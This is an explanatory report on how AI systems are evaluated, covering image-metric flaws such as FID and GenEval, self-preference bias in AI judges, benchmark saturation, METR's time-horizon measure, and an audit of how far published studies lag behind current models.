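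These metrics did less badly than ROUGE, however. SUPERT, a quality metric, ranked all three systems correctly on XSum, and on CNN it only swapped GPT-3 and BRIO, by a tiny margin. Both quality metrics tended to give higher scores to systems that copied more from the article. GPT-3 copied less than BRIO on CNN articles and more on BBC ones, so this tendency lowered its scores relative to BRIO's on CNN and raised them on the BBC. The accuracy metrics also measured something different from the annotators' preferences. Stronger evidence against them is that they gave GPT-3 low scores on three of the four collections, although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read its summaries.

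### How FID scores images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) relies on Inception-v3, a network that researchers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, such as breeds of dog. To score a generator, a researcher runs tens of thousands of its images and a large set of real ones through the network. For each image the researcher discards the category and keeps 2,048 numbers, or features, from a late stage of the calculation. The next step is to find the average of each feature in both sets of images (μ) and a table of how the features vary and move together (Σ). With r for real and g for generated,

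FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr[Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^(1/2)]

The first term measures how far apart the averages are. The second measures how much the patterns of variation differ, with Tr adding up the diagonal entries of the resulting table. Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula simplifies to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs, and 6 with a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

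FID therefore assumes that Inception's features capture what people notice, and that averages and variation describe those features well enough. The second assumption can fail badly. *Cursive* (2026) cites a demonstration that unrecognisable images can get a better FID than genuine photographs if the averages and variation of their features match the reference set. Ordinary generators don't produce such images, so the choice of features matters more when comparing real systems.

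### Diffusion models and human judges

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators for much of the time that FID was becoming standard. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models, which overtook GANs, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 models. Participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. A model's human error rate is the share of images people got wrong, so the most realistic models have the highest rates.

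| Collection | Content | Models tested | Realism according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures of objects | 13 | Diffusion first, then GANs |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | 11 | Diffusion first |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Bedrooms | 8 | Diffusion first |
| FFHQ | Faces | 9 | Diffusion and GANs level |

Diffusion models were clearly ahead on three of the four datasets, but FID often ranked GANs above them. FID tracked human judgment well only on CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset.

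FID's failure on faces is hard to explain as a lag behind the technology. People saw no clear difference between faces from diffusion models and faces from GANs, so there was no improvement for FID to fail to reflect, yet its scores still didn't track their judgments. When the team mapped which parts of an image influenced the score, the important regions in portraits were mostly outside the face. Inception seems poorly suited to evaluating faces, whichever technology generated them. However, the sample was small, and GANs were the only type with more than one model in the face experiment.

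FID's defenders can reasonably reply to the other results that people looking at single images can judge only realism, while FID also rewards variety. A generator that always produced the same realistic image of a spaniel would fool human judges but should still get a poor FID score. If diffusion models were more realistic but more repetitive, the human ratings and the FID scores could both be right.

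The team tested this on ImageNet by measuring how varied each model's images were within a category. GigaGAN, an adversarial model, matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, but had a better FID. The researchers also checked whether people were mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes, which would have counted against the more varied models, and found that they weren't. The variety measure isn't fully independent of the team's conclusion, because it used features from DINOv2, the network they went on to recommend.

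DINOv2 learned from a large and varied set of images without category labels. When the team kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, the scores matched human judgments much better. Two other networks trained without category labels, CLIP and MAE, also did well. A newer network trained on labels, with far more categories than Inception, missed the same things Inception did, which suggests that the problem was what Inception had learned to do, not just its age. The team chose DINOv2 from several networks using the same human data it then reported, which slightly overstates DINOv2's advantage.

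Researchers still disagree about how much the replacement helps. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that any network trained for recognition learns to ignore texture and sharpness, because it must recognize a dog even in a blurred image, and that DINOv2 and CLIP share this weakness. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) finds that agreement with human judgments depends strongly on the choice of network.

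### Why FID is still in use

Three years after that experiment, *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) still called FID "arguably the most widely used" measure, although its scores no longer made sense for the best generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that 50,000 real ImageNet photographs have an FID of 1.68 when compared with the photographs used for training. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower. Taken literally, these scores mean that the generated images are more realistic than real photographs, but people in the team's study preferred the real photographs to the images from every generator tested.

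Yang and colleagues also trained a generator directly to improve its Fréchet distance, using a different network's features each time. They scored the results with FID and with an average over six networks, scaled so that real photographs score 1.

| Features used in training | FID | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
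| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions, more than doubled the generator's FID, yet the researchers thought its objects looked better formed than those of the version trained on Inception. This was their own judgement of the samples, because the preference study tested generators trained on a combination of networks instead. The six-network average favours the SigLIP version because SigLIP is one of the six. CLIP gives a fairer comparison because none of these versions trained on it, and the SigLIP version's CLIP score was still much better, at 10.8 against 21.1 (lower is better). But CLIP also learned from captions, so the two networks may score images similarly.

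Researchers who know FID's flaws still have practical reasons to report it. It makes many variants of a system easy to compare. For example, in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it alongside a similar score to judge six ways of combining diffusion models. Yang and colleagues report it so that readers can compare their results with earlier ones. Each new paper that reports FID gives later researchers another reason to report it. They lose little by reporting it beside other measures, but if they use it to decide which generator to develop further, they could easily discard the better one.

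### An image judge that fell behind

FID does not measure whether an image matches its written prompt. Many developers test this with GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that name objects, colours, numbers and positions. One network detects the requested objects in each image, and another classifies their colours. *GenEval* (2023) reports that this automatic scoring agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement among annotators.

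In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) rechecked GenEval using 23,226 new human judgments of images from eight models dating from 2022 to 2025. The last column below is a calculation that assumes the judge was still wrong 17% of the time, on good and bad images alike. If people pass H% of a model's images, such a judge would pass [0.83 × H + 0.17 × (100 − H)]% of them.

| Model | GenEval's score | People's score | Expected from a judge wrong 17% of the time |
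|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78.4 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human judgments for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. That error is several times larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers on new image models often claim.

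Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in how the images look. The object-finding network learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but failed to find one in Bagel's image, though people accepted that image.

The last column suggests that most of the gap would have opened even without such cases. The assumed judge is at least as accurate as GenEval was in 2023, and its scores are within 4 points of the actual ones for every model. When a generator gets about half its images right, the good images that the judge wrongly fails and the bad ones it wrongly passes roughly cancel out, so the score was a fair proxy while generators were mediocre. A generator that gets 93% right produces hardly any bad images for the judge to pass by mistake, so nearly all the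 judge's errors lower its score.

However, the judge's errors evidently affect some models more than others, as the idea of drift requires. GenEval put Gemini behind Bagel by 3.4 points, while people put it ahead by 5.4, and a uniform error rate can't explain such misrankings.

The error also hid the fact that the benchmark was close to saturation. When the models used longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini's images, but its GenEval score was 82.1, which suggested plenty of room for improvement.

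Developers have started to correct for this. *EPIC* (2026) still reports GenEval scores but treats them as secondary, and it used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 images that the old judge had failed. GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them (84%), which is roughly the expected share. If a generator is right 95% of the time and the judge is wrong 17% of the time, about 80% of the failures will be the judge's mistakes.

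### AI models as judges

General AI models that can read images now do most of this work, and they do it well on specific questions. For *GenOlympiad* (2026), people answered 365 questions about generated images, such as whether the dice in a picture add up to the requested total. The automatic verdict matched theirs on 348, or 95.3%. *UniGenBench++* (2025) found that Google's Gemini and human judges ranked ten image models almost identically, with nine of the ten in the same place or one place apart. GPT-5.6, a different company's model, gave consistent results as the judge.

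Choosing the better of two written answers is harder because there is less to check and more room for taste. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to judge answers from all four. Each judge was a different model from the one that wrote its family's answers, so none graded its own work.

The researchers tested for favouritism by holding the answers fixed and comparing the judges, checking, for example, whether Yi's answers did better with the Yi judge than with the other three. All four families showed favouritism, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. A simpler measure, whether a judge rates its own family's answers above everyone else's, mixes favouritism with answer quality. By that measure Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen's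 answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

The judges most likely favoured text from their own model family because it was more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it reads, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, piece by piece, as text from other families. Controlling for this difference removed 61% of the family effect. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the favouritism, since something else about the text could produce both.

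These were fairly weak judges. They often changed their verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, and they matched the human consensus only 57% of the time. Stronger models may be less biased, but other studies have found similar biases in them. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored one another's image captions. All 12 favoured their own, even after adjustments for caption quality and how generously each judge scored. Combining several judges reduced the bias. Hiding the models' names would do little, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which judges favoured their own answers slightly less when they could see who had written them.

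If judges favour familiar text, they should get worse as the systems they judge change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that have known answers, mostly hard mathematics problems. The researchers trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models, then gave them pairs from newer, stronger models. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell for every judge and every training method.

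Stronger models may just make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to detect. To separate the two explanations, the team trained new judges on the newer answers and gave them the same test. The new judges did better in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the decline came from out-of-date training. They were also about as accurate as the old judges on the older answers. Finding out that the old judges needed replacing, however, required questions whose answers were already known.

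## Exam-style benchmarks after reasoning models and agents

Most well-known benchmarks for language models up to 2024 were exams whose questions had known answers, so testers could check the answers without judging how well the system expressed them. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the tasks were usually text only, easy to grade, and possible for expert humans to do in several hours. Designers often treated the experts' score as the target for models.

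El Filali and Bedar explain that on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, testers often compare the probabilities a model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text and count the most likely letter as its answer. This method is repeatable and takes little compute, but the model writes nothing, so it can't work through the question before answering.

### GPQA from release to saturation

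David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023, an exam designed so that searching the web would help little. Its 448 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. Experts got 65% of the questions in their own field right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full web access and over half an hour spent on each question. Guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%.

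Developers usually report scores on Diamond, a subset of 198 of these questions. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported that GPT-4o got about 50% of them right, experts with PhDs about 70%, and o1 more than 75%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered GPQA clearly saturated, after what it called "remarkable staying power".

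Reasoning models' scores depend on how long they work on a question, so the assumption that a model either knows an answer or doesn't no longer holds. These models also outscored experts, whose results had been assumed to be the highest possible, and after that nobody could say what a good score was. If Lambert is right that wrong official answers usually limit scores to 90 to 95%, the best models also had little left to gain.

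Automatic marking held up much better. A correct letter earns the mark however the model found it, so GPQA doesn't favor output that resembles the old technology's, as BLEU does. Scores rose by roughly 25 points when reasoning models arrived, and GPQA correctly ranked the new models above the old ones.

Agents made GPQA less relevant, though no less accurate. Each multiple-choice question ends when the model picks an answer, while an agent has to make many decisions in a row and notice when one has gone wrong, so a high GPQA score is weak evidence that a model can work well as an agent.

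### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest possible score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the maximum, as when five models are stuck at 30%, the benchmark has stagnated. A paradigm shift, such as the arrival of reasoning models, could make a stagnated benchmark useful again.

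To measure this, the team took the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone might typically produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m}

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the models tie and close to 0 when the gap is several times the noise. Ordinarily m would be the number of questions, but the team used the square root of that number so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results.

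Suppose the best model scores 93% on a 198-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, a difference of six questions. If m is the square root of the number of questions, it is about 14, R is 0.29 and the index is 0.92, which the team classes as very high saturation. If m is the full 198, R is 1.07 and the index is 0.32, which is moderate. The choice of m changes the label, even though the gap could easily be due to chance in either case.

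Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or 48%. Their ranking of the benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than that share. When they recalculated the index with full question counts, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Full counts can only lower the index, so they would also lower the share. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated at a low level.

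| Possible protection | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the questions private | No clear effect | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private |
| Open-ended answers | No clear effect | The groups were of similar size and age, so this is fairly good evidence |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks were younger, at 33 months on average against 49 |
| Avoiding questions built from templates | No clear effect | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |
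| Questions chosen by experts | Less saturation at similar ages | Age still differed between the groups |
| More questions | Less saturation | The formula partly guarantees this |

The paper concludes that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark, but four private benchmarks are hardly enough to establish that. Its finding on age is more informative. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, but so were 43% of those less than two years old. The difference isn't statistically significant, so being new was not much protection either.

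### Hidden differences and false ones

Saturation hides differences between models, whereas mismeasurement distorts them and can happen at any score. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, reached a plateau that could have been mistaken for saturation. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, on many of the tasks models kept failing, automatic checks rejected working solutions, which made scores too low. OpenAI also found that results increasingly reflected whether models had seen the relevant code in training, which made scores too high. Using harder bugs would have given models more room to improve but would not have corrected either error.

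Making an exam harder can introduce a new error. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that its creators assembled because models had scored above 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, and the organisers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer.

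Some of those models must have missed questions they would have got right on another try. The organisers kept these questions, so the first scores made the models look slightly worse than they were, and a new model of the same ability would have scored higher. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the leading models did badly when the exam came out in early 2025 and that Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%. Most of that rise is surely progress, but a little of it may come from how the organisers chose the questions.

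### Measuring models in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, replaced the percentage score with a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six attempts at every task, with tools, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

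ln[p / (1 − p)] = b × log₂(h / t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, which means that GPT-5 should complete about half of the tasks that take a professional that long. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 works for that long, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. If b were 0.6 (an invented figure), GPT-5 would complete 23% of tasks that take a person about nine hours, four times as long, and 80% of tasks that take a person about 28 minutes.

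The 50% is an average over very different tasks. Among those that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people evidently explains only part of how hard it is for a model.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, although difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases, so a chart of time horizons overstates progress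 between 2 and 30 minutes.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual workers differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, and GPT-5's could be anywhere from about 1 hour to more than 5. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to better workers, which could also change the trend.

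METR also acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and the people who do them are new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam expected from a trend line were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the longer horizons from scores on a different index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Still, the gap is in the direction METR's warning would suggest, and it is too large to ignore when using time horizons to predict how much office work AI can take over.

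The method also needs some tasks that the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes a warning about such results from Rein, the creator of GPQA, who now works at METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May 2026 METR added a notice calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

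METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection includes much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete some that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

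These longer readings rest on weaker human data. Cotra had already noted that METR guesses the human time for long tasks more often than it measures it, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer. The labor needed for measurement explains why. Having three professionals attempt each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and the hours required double whenever the horizon does.

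METR also tested the models on tasks that require judgment, and they did much worse. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't imply a week-long horizon on research.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Benchmarks became harder as models improved, so they mostly measured the best that a model could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's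 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Weaker models fell much further, one of them to below 19%.

Random mistakes alone could explain a fall of this size among the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. But repetition matters a great deal for agents, because one that needed 50 such steps to go right, and never checked its work, would complete the job only 22% of the time.

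The stricter score also helps with saturation. The top five models were within 2 points of one another on single tries, but their consistency scores on the same questions were spread over 12 points. The exam could still distinguish between the models, but the usual scoring method discarded much of the information needed to do so.

The results make models look less reliable on easy questions than they generally are. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in four tries. Questions about images also produced 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer, the technique that raised their scores above the experts' on GPQA, helped much less with image questions, such as counting coffee mugs, than with text.

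### What can replace the old design

Epoch AI advises benchmark designers to give up at least one feature of the old design. They can use images, set longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or ask for more than human experts can do.

Images were still an easy way to find models' weaknesses in May 2026. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best model scored around 40%, while a few informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The results of Humanity's First Exam six months later support using images to find weaknesses.

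Longer tasks are a less lasting solution. On one test that fills a model's working memory with data, Claude Mythos scored 80%, when no earlier model had reached 40%. Epoch AI expected tests based on very long software projects to stay useful longer, but METR's experience suggests that they will constantly need to be extended.

When answers are hard to grade, who should judge them is again a problem. Epoch AI's solution is to use judges from professions that already assess people's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. This avoids AI judges' bias towards familiar text, but it is too slow for a developer who wants to compare 50 versions of a model within days.

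Tasks beyond human ability can still be graded automatically. Epoch AI collects unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Another benchmark, PostTrainBench, measures how well one AI system can train another, and its scores need not stop at the human level. Models have since begun to make progress on problems of this kind. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Solving such a problem is strong evidence of ability, but a handful of solved problems isn't enough to rank ten models.

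The human standard also varies between the newer tests. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 recruited 486 members of the public and had ten newcomers try each puzzle game. They kept a game if at least two people finished it, and set the human standard for each level at the typical number of moves among the players who completed it. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means the level of an ordinary person who succeeded, while on GPQA it meant that of a scientist in the right field. A model can be above human level on one test and below it on the other.

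### Whether new benchmarks arrive in time

One defense of current practice is that researchers notice when a benchmark stops working and soon build another. The dates partly support this. Humanity's Last Exam appeared within months of the first reasoning models, and METR introduced time horizons, a measure suited to long tasks, in March 2025, early in the era of agents. This was faster than the telephone analysts, who took years to change their measures.

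But Humanity's Last Exam was still a closed-ended exam. It restored the difficulty that MMLU had lost, but it did not test whether a model could carry out a long piece of work. METR's project is a better test of the defence because METR had the right kind of measure and anticipated the problem. METR describes its plans and changes in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later updates.

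| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | METR reports that models can already do many of its tasks, which mostly take people 8 hours or less, and that it is building longer ones |
| January 2026 | METR expands the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubles those of 8 hours or longer, from 14 to 31 |
| February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper limit the enlarged collection can't pin down |
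| May 2026 | METR adds an early Claude Mythos Preview and warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable |
| November 2026 | METR publishes results from a new collection with much longer tasks |

About three weeks after the January expansion, a model exceeded the range it could measure, and the next expansion took nine months. During that time the chart could show that new models were better than old ones but not by how much. METR disclosed the problem promptly, so careful readers weren't misled, but they had no better number to use.

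Even specialists expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her central estimate within weeks, and by November the best models had horizons of about a working week, though on a different set of tasks.

A new benchmark also has to be widely adopted before it can replace an old one. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. Of these, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in a single release. People who work in industry made up 44% of the benchmarks' authors, and the share was higher for benchmarks published that year. AI developers have some say in how others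 judge them, since each can highlight the tests that suit its model. Despite the many new benchmarks in 2025, anyone comparing models from different developers often had to rely on one of the few that most developers reported, such as GPQA Diamond.

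## Published studies that test superseded models

An Oxford University study found that people who asked AI for health advice often got wrong answers. Participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time the study reached the news, ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. Readers who take the result as a finding about AI in general are applying it to models the study didn't test.

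Testers can run a benchmark on each new model, but most studies test their models once. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, examines how far the models tested in published studies trailed the best available and how much the studies disclose about their tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models from 2022 with models from 2026 requires a scale that covers both, and single benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide one. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

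expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three together, using the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

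A 10-point gap on the index changes scores more on some tests than on others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult by this measure, but scores rise faster on ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. GPT-5.5 scores about 9 points higher on the index than GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't measure how much better the newer model reads a heart trace.

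### From 112,303 records to 18,574

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". The search returned 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested at least one named, released model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal research, and reported a numerical result. That left 18,574 papers, about one in six. The main comparison uses the 12,668 whose main model had an ECI score and could be matched to a date.

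The search found an estimated 60% of eligible papers in two large topics, and the papers it missed had tested slightly older models, if anything. A more serious problem is that two human coders often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one. Their agreement fell below the level at which the study plan required work to stop, but Gringras and Salahshoor continued, replacing the coders' judgments with a mechanical rule that picks the most capable model each paper tested. This rule produces a smaller gap than other choices would. Picking the model furthest behind would raise the median gap from 10.45 points to 14.01.

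### Older models, weaker siblings and missing settings

The audit divides the gap into three parts. The tested model may be older than the best one available. It may be a weaker model from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already out. Or the paper may not disclose settings such as whether the model could reason at length or use tools.

The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. This gap reflects both the age of the models tested and the use of weaker siblings. Among the 4,014 papers whose model had a stronger sibling, the median gap between siblings was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on one release date. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 make up 2,588 of the comparisons, and the audit dates them exactly 90 days apart, the most its rule allows. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would exclude these pairs and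 lower the median to 8.54.

Few papers reported their settings.

| Information | Where | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on | Abstract | 2.2% of 1,044 |
| Whether reasoning was on | Full text | 21.2% of 524 |
| When the tests took place | Full text | 18.4% of 4,757 |
| Every setting that applied to the model | Full text | 1.2% of 3,052 |

An abstract has little room for settings, so the 21.2% is a fairer measure of disclosure than the 2.2%. But many readers see only the abstract, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose 23% with each publication year. Some of these papers had better grounds than others, but the audit counts a claim based on ten leading models the same as one based on a single weak model.

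### Why the gap grew

The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards.

Many papers from 2023 tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. By 2024, GPT-4 was the most common choice, and it was still nearly as good as the best models. Epoch AI gives it a score of 126, compared with 130 for the best model of June 2024. Then reasoning models arrived, and the top score began to rise by 14 points a year. GPT-4o, the most common choice in 2025 papers, scores about 129, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 143 by December 2024.

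Researchers could therefore have stayed the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. A nine-month delay meant a small capability gap in mid-2024 and a gap of about 10 points in 2026. This is consistent with framework lag.

### What the missing dates do to the headline figure

For most papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess when the tests took place. They assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then repeated the calculation with other delays.

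| Assumed delay between testing and publication | Median gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Assuming a longer delay shrinks the gap because the tested model is then compared with earlier, weaker rivals. Among the 746 papers that state their dates and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, close to the figure for an assumed delay of a year. The 180-day assumption may therefore be too short. But authors who record their dates may also choose models more carefully, and their papers are not typical by field, since 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would help separate the two explanations. A median gap much larger than 3.52 points would mean that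 the assumption is at fault.

The 10.45 figure is therefore a weak estimate of how outdated the researchers' choices were when they ran their tests. The figure for no delay, a median gap of about 15 points, is more useful because it requires almost no guessing. It compares nearly every model with the best one available on the day the paper appeared. How much of the gap comes from the choice of model, and how much from the time it takes to write, review and publish a paper, remains uncertain.

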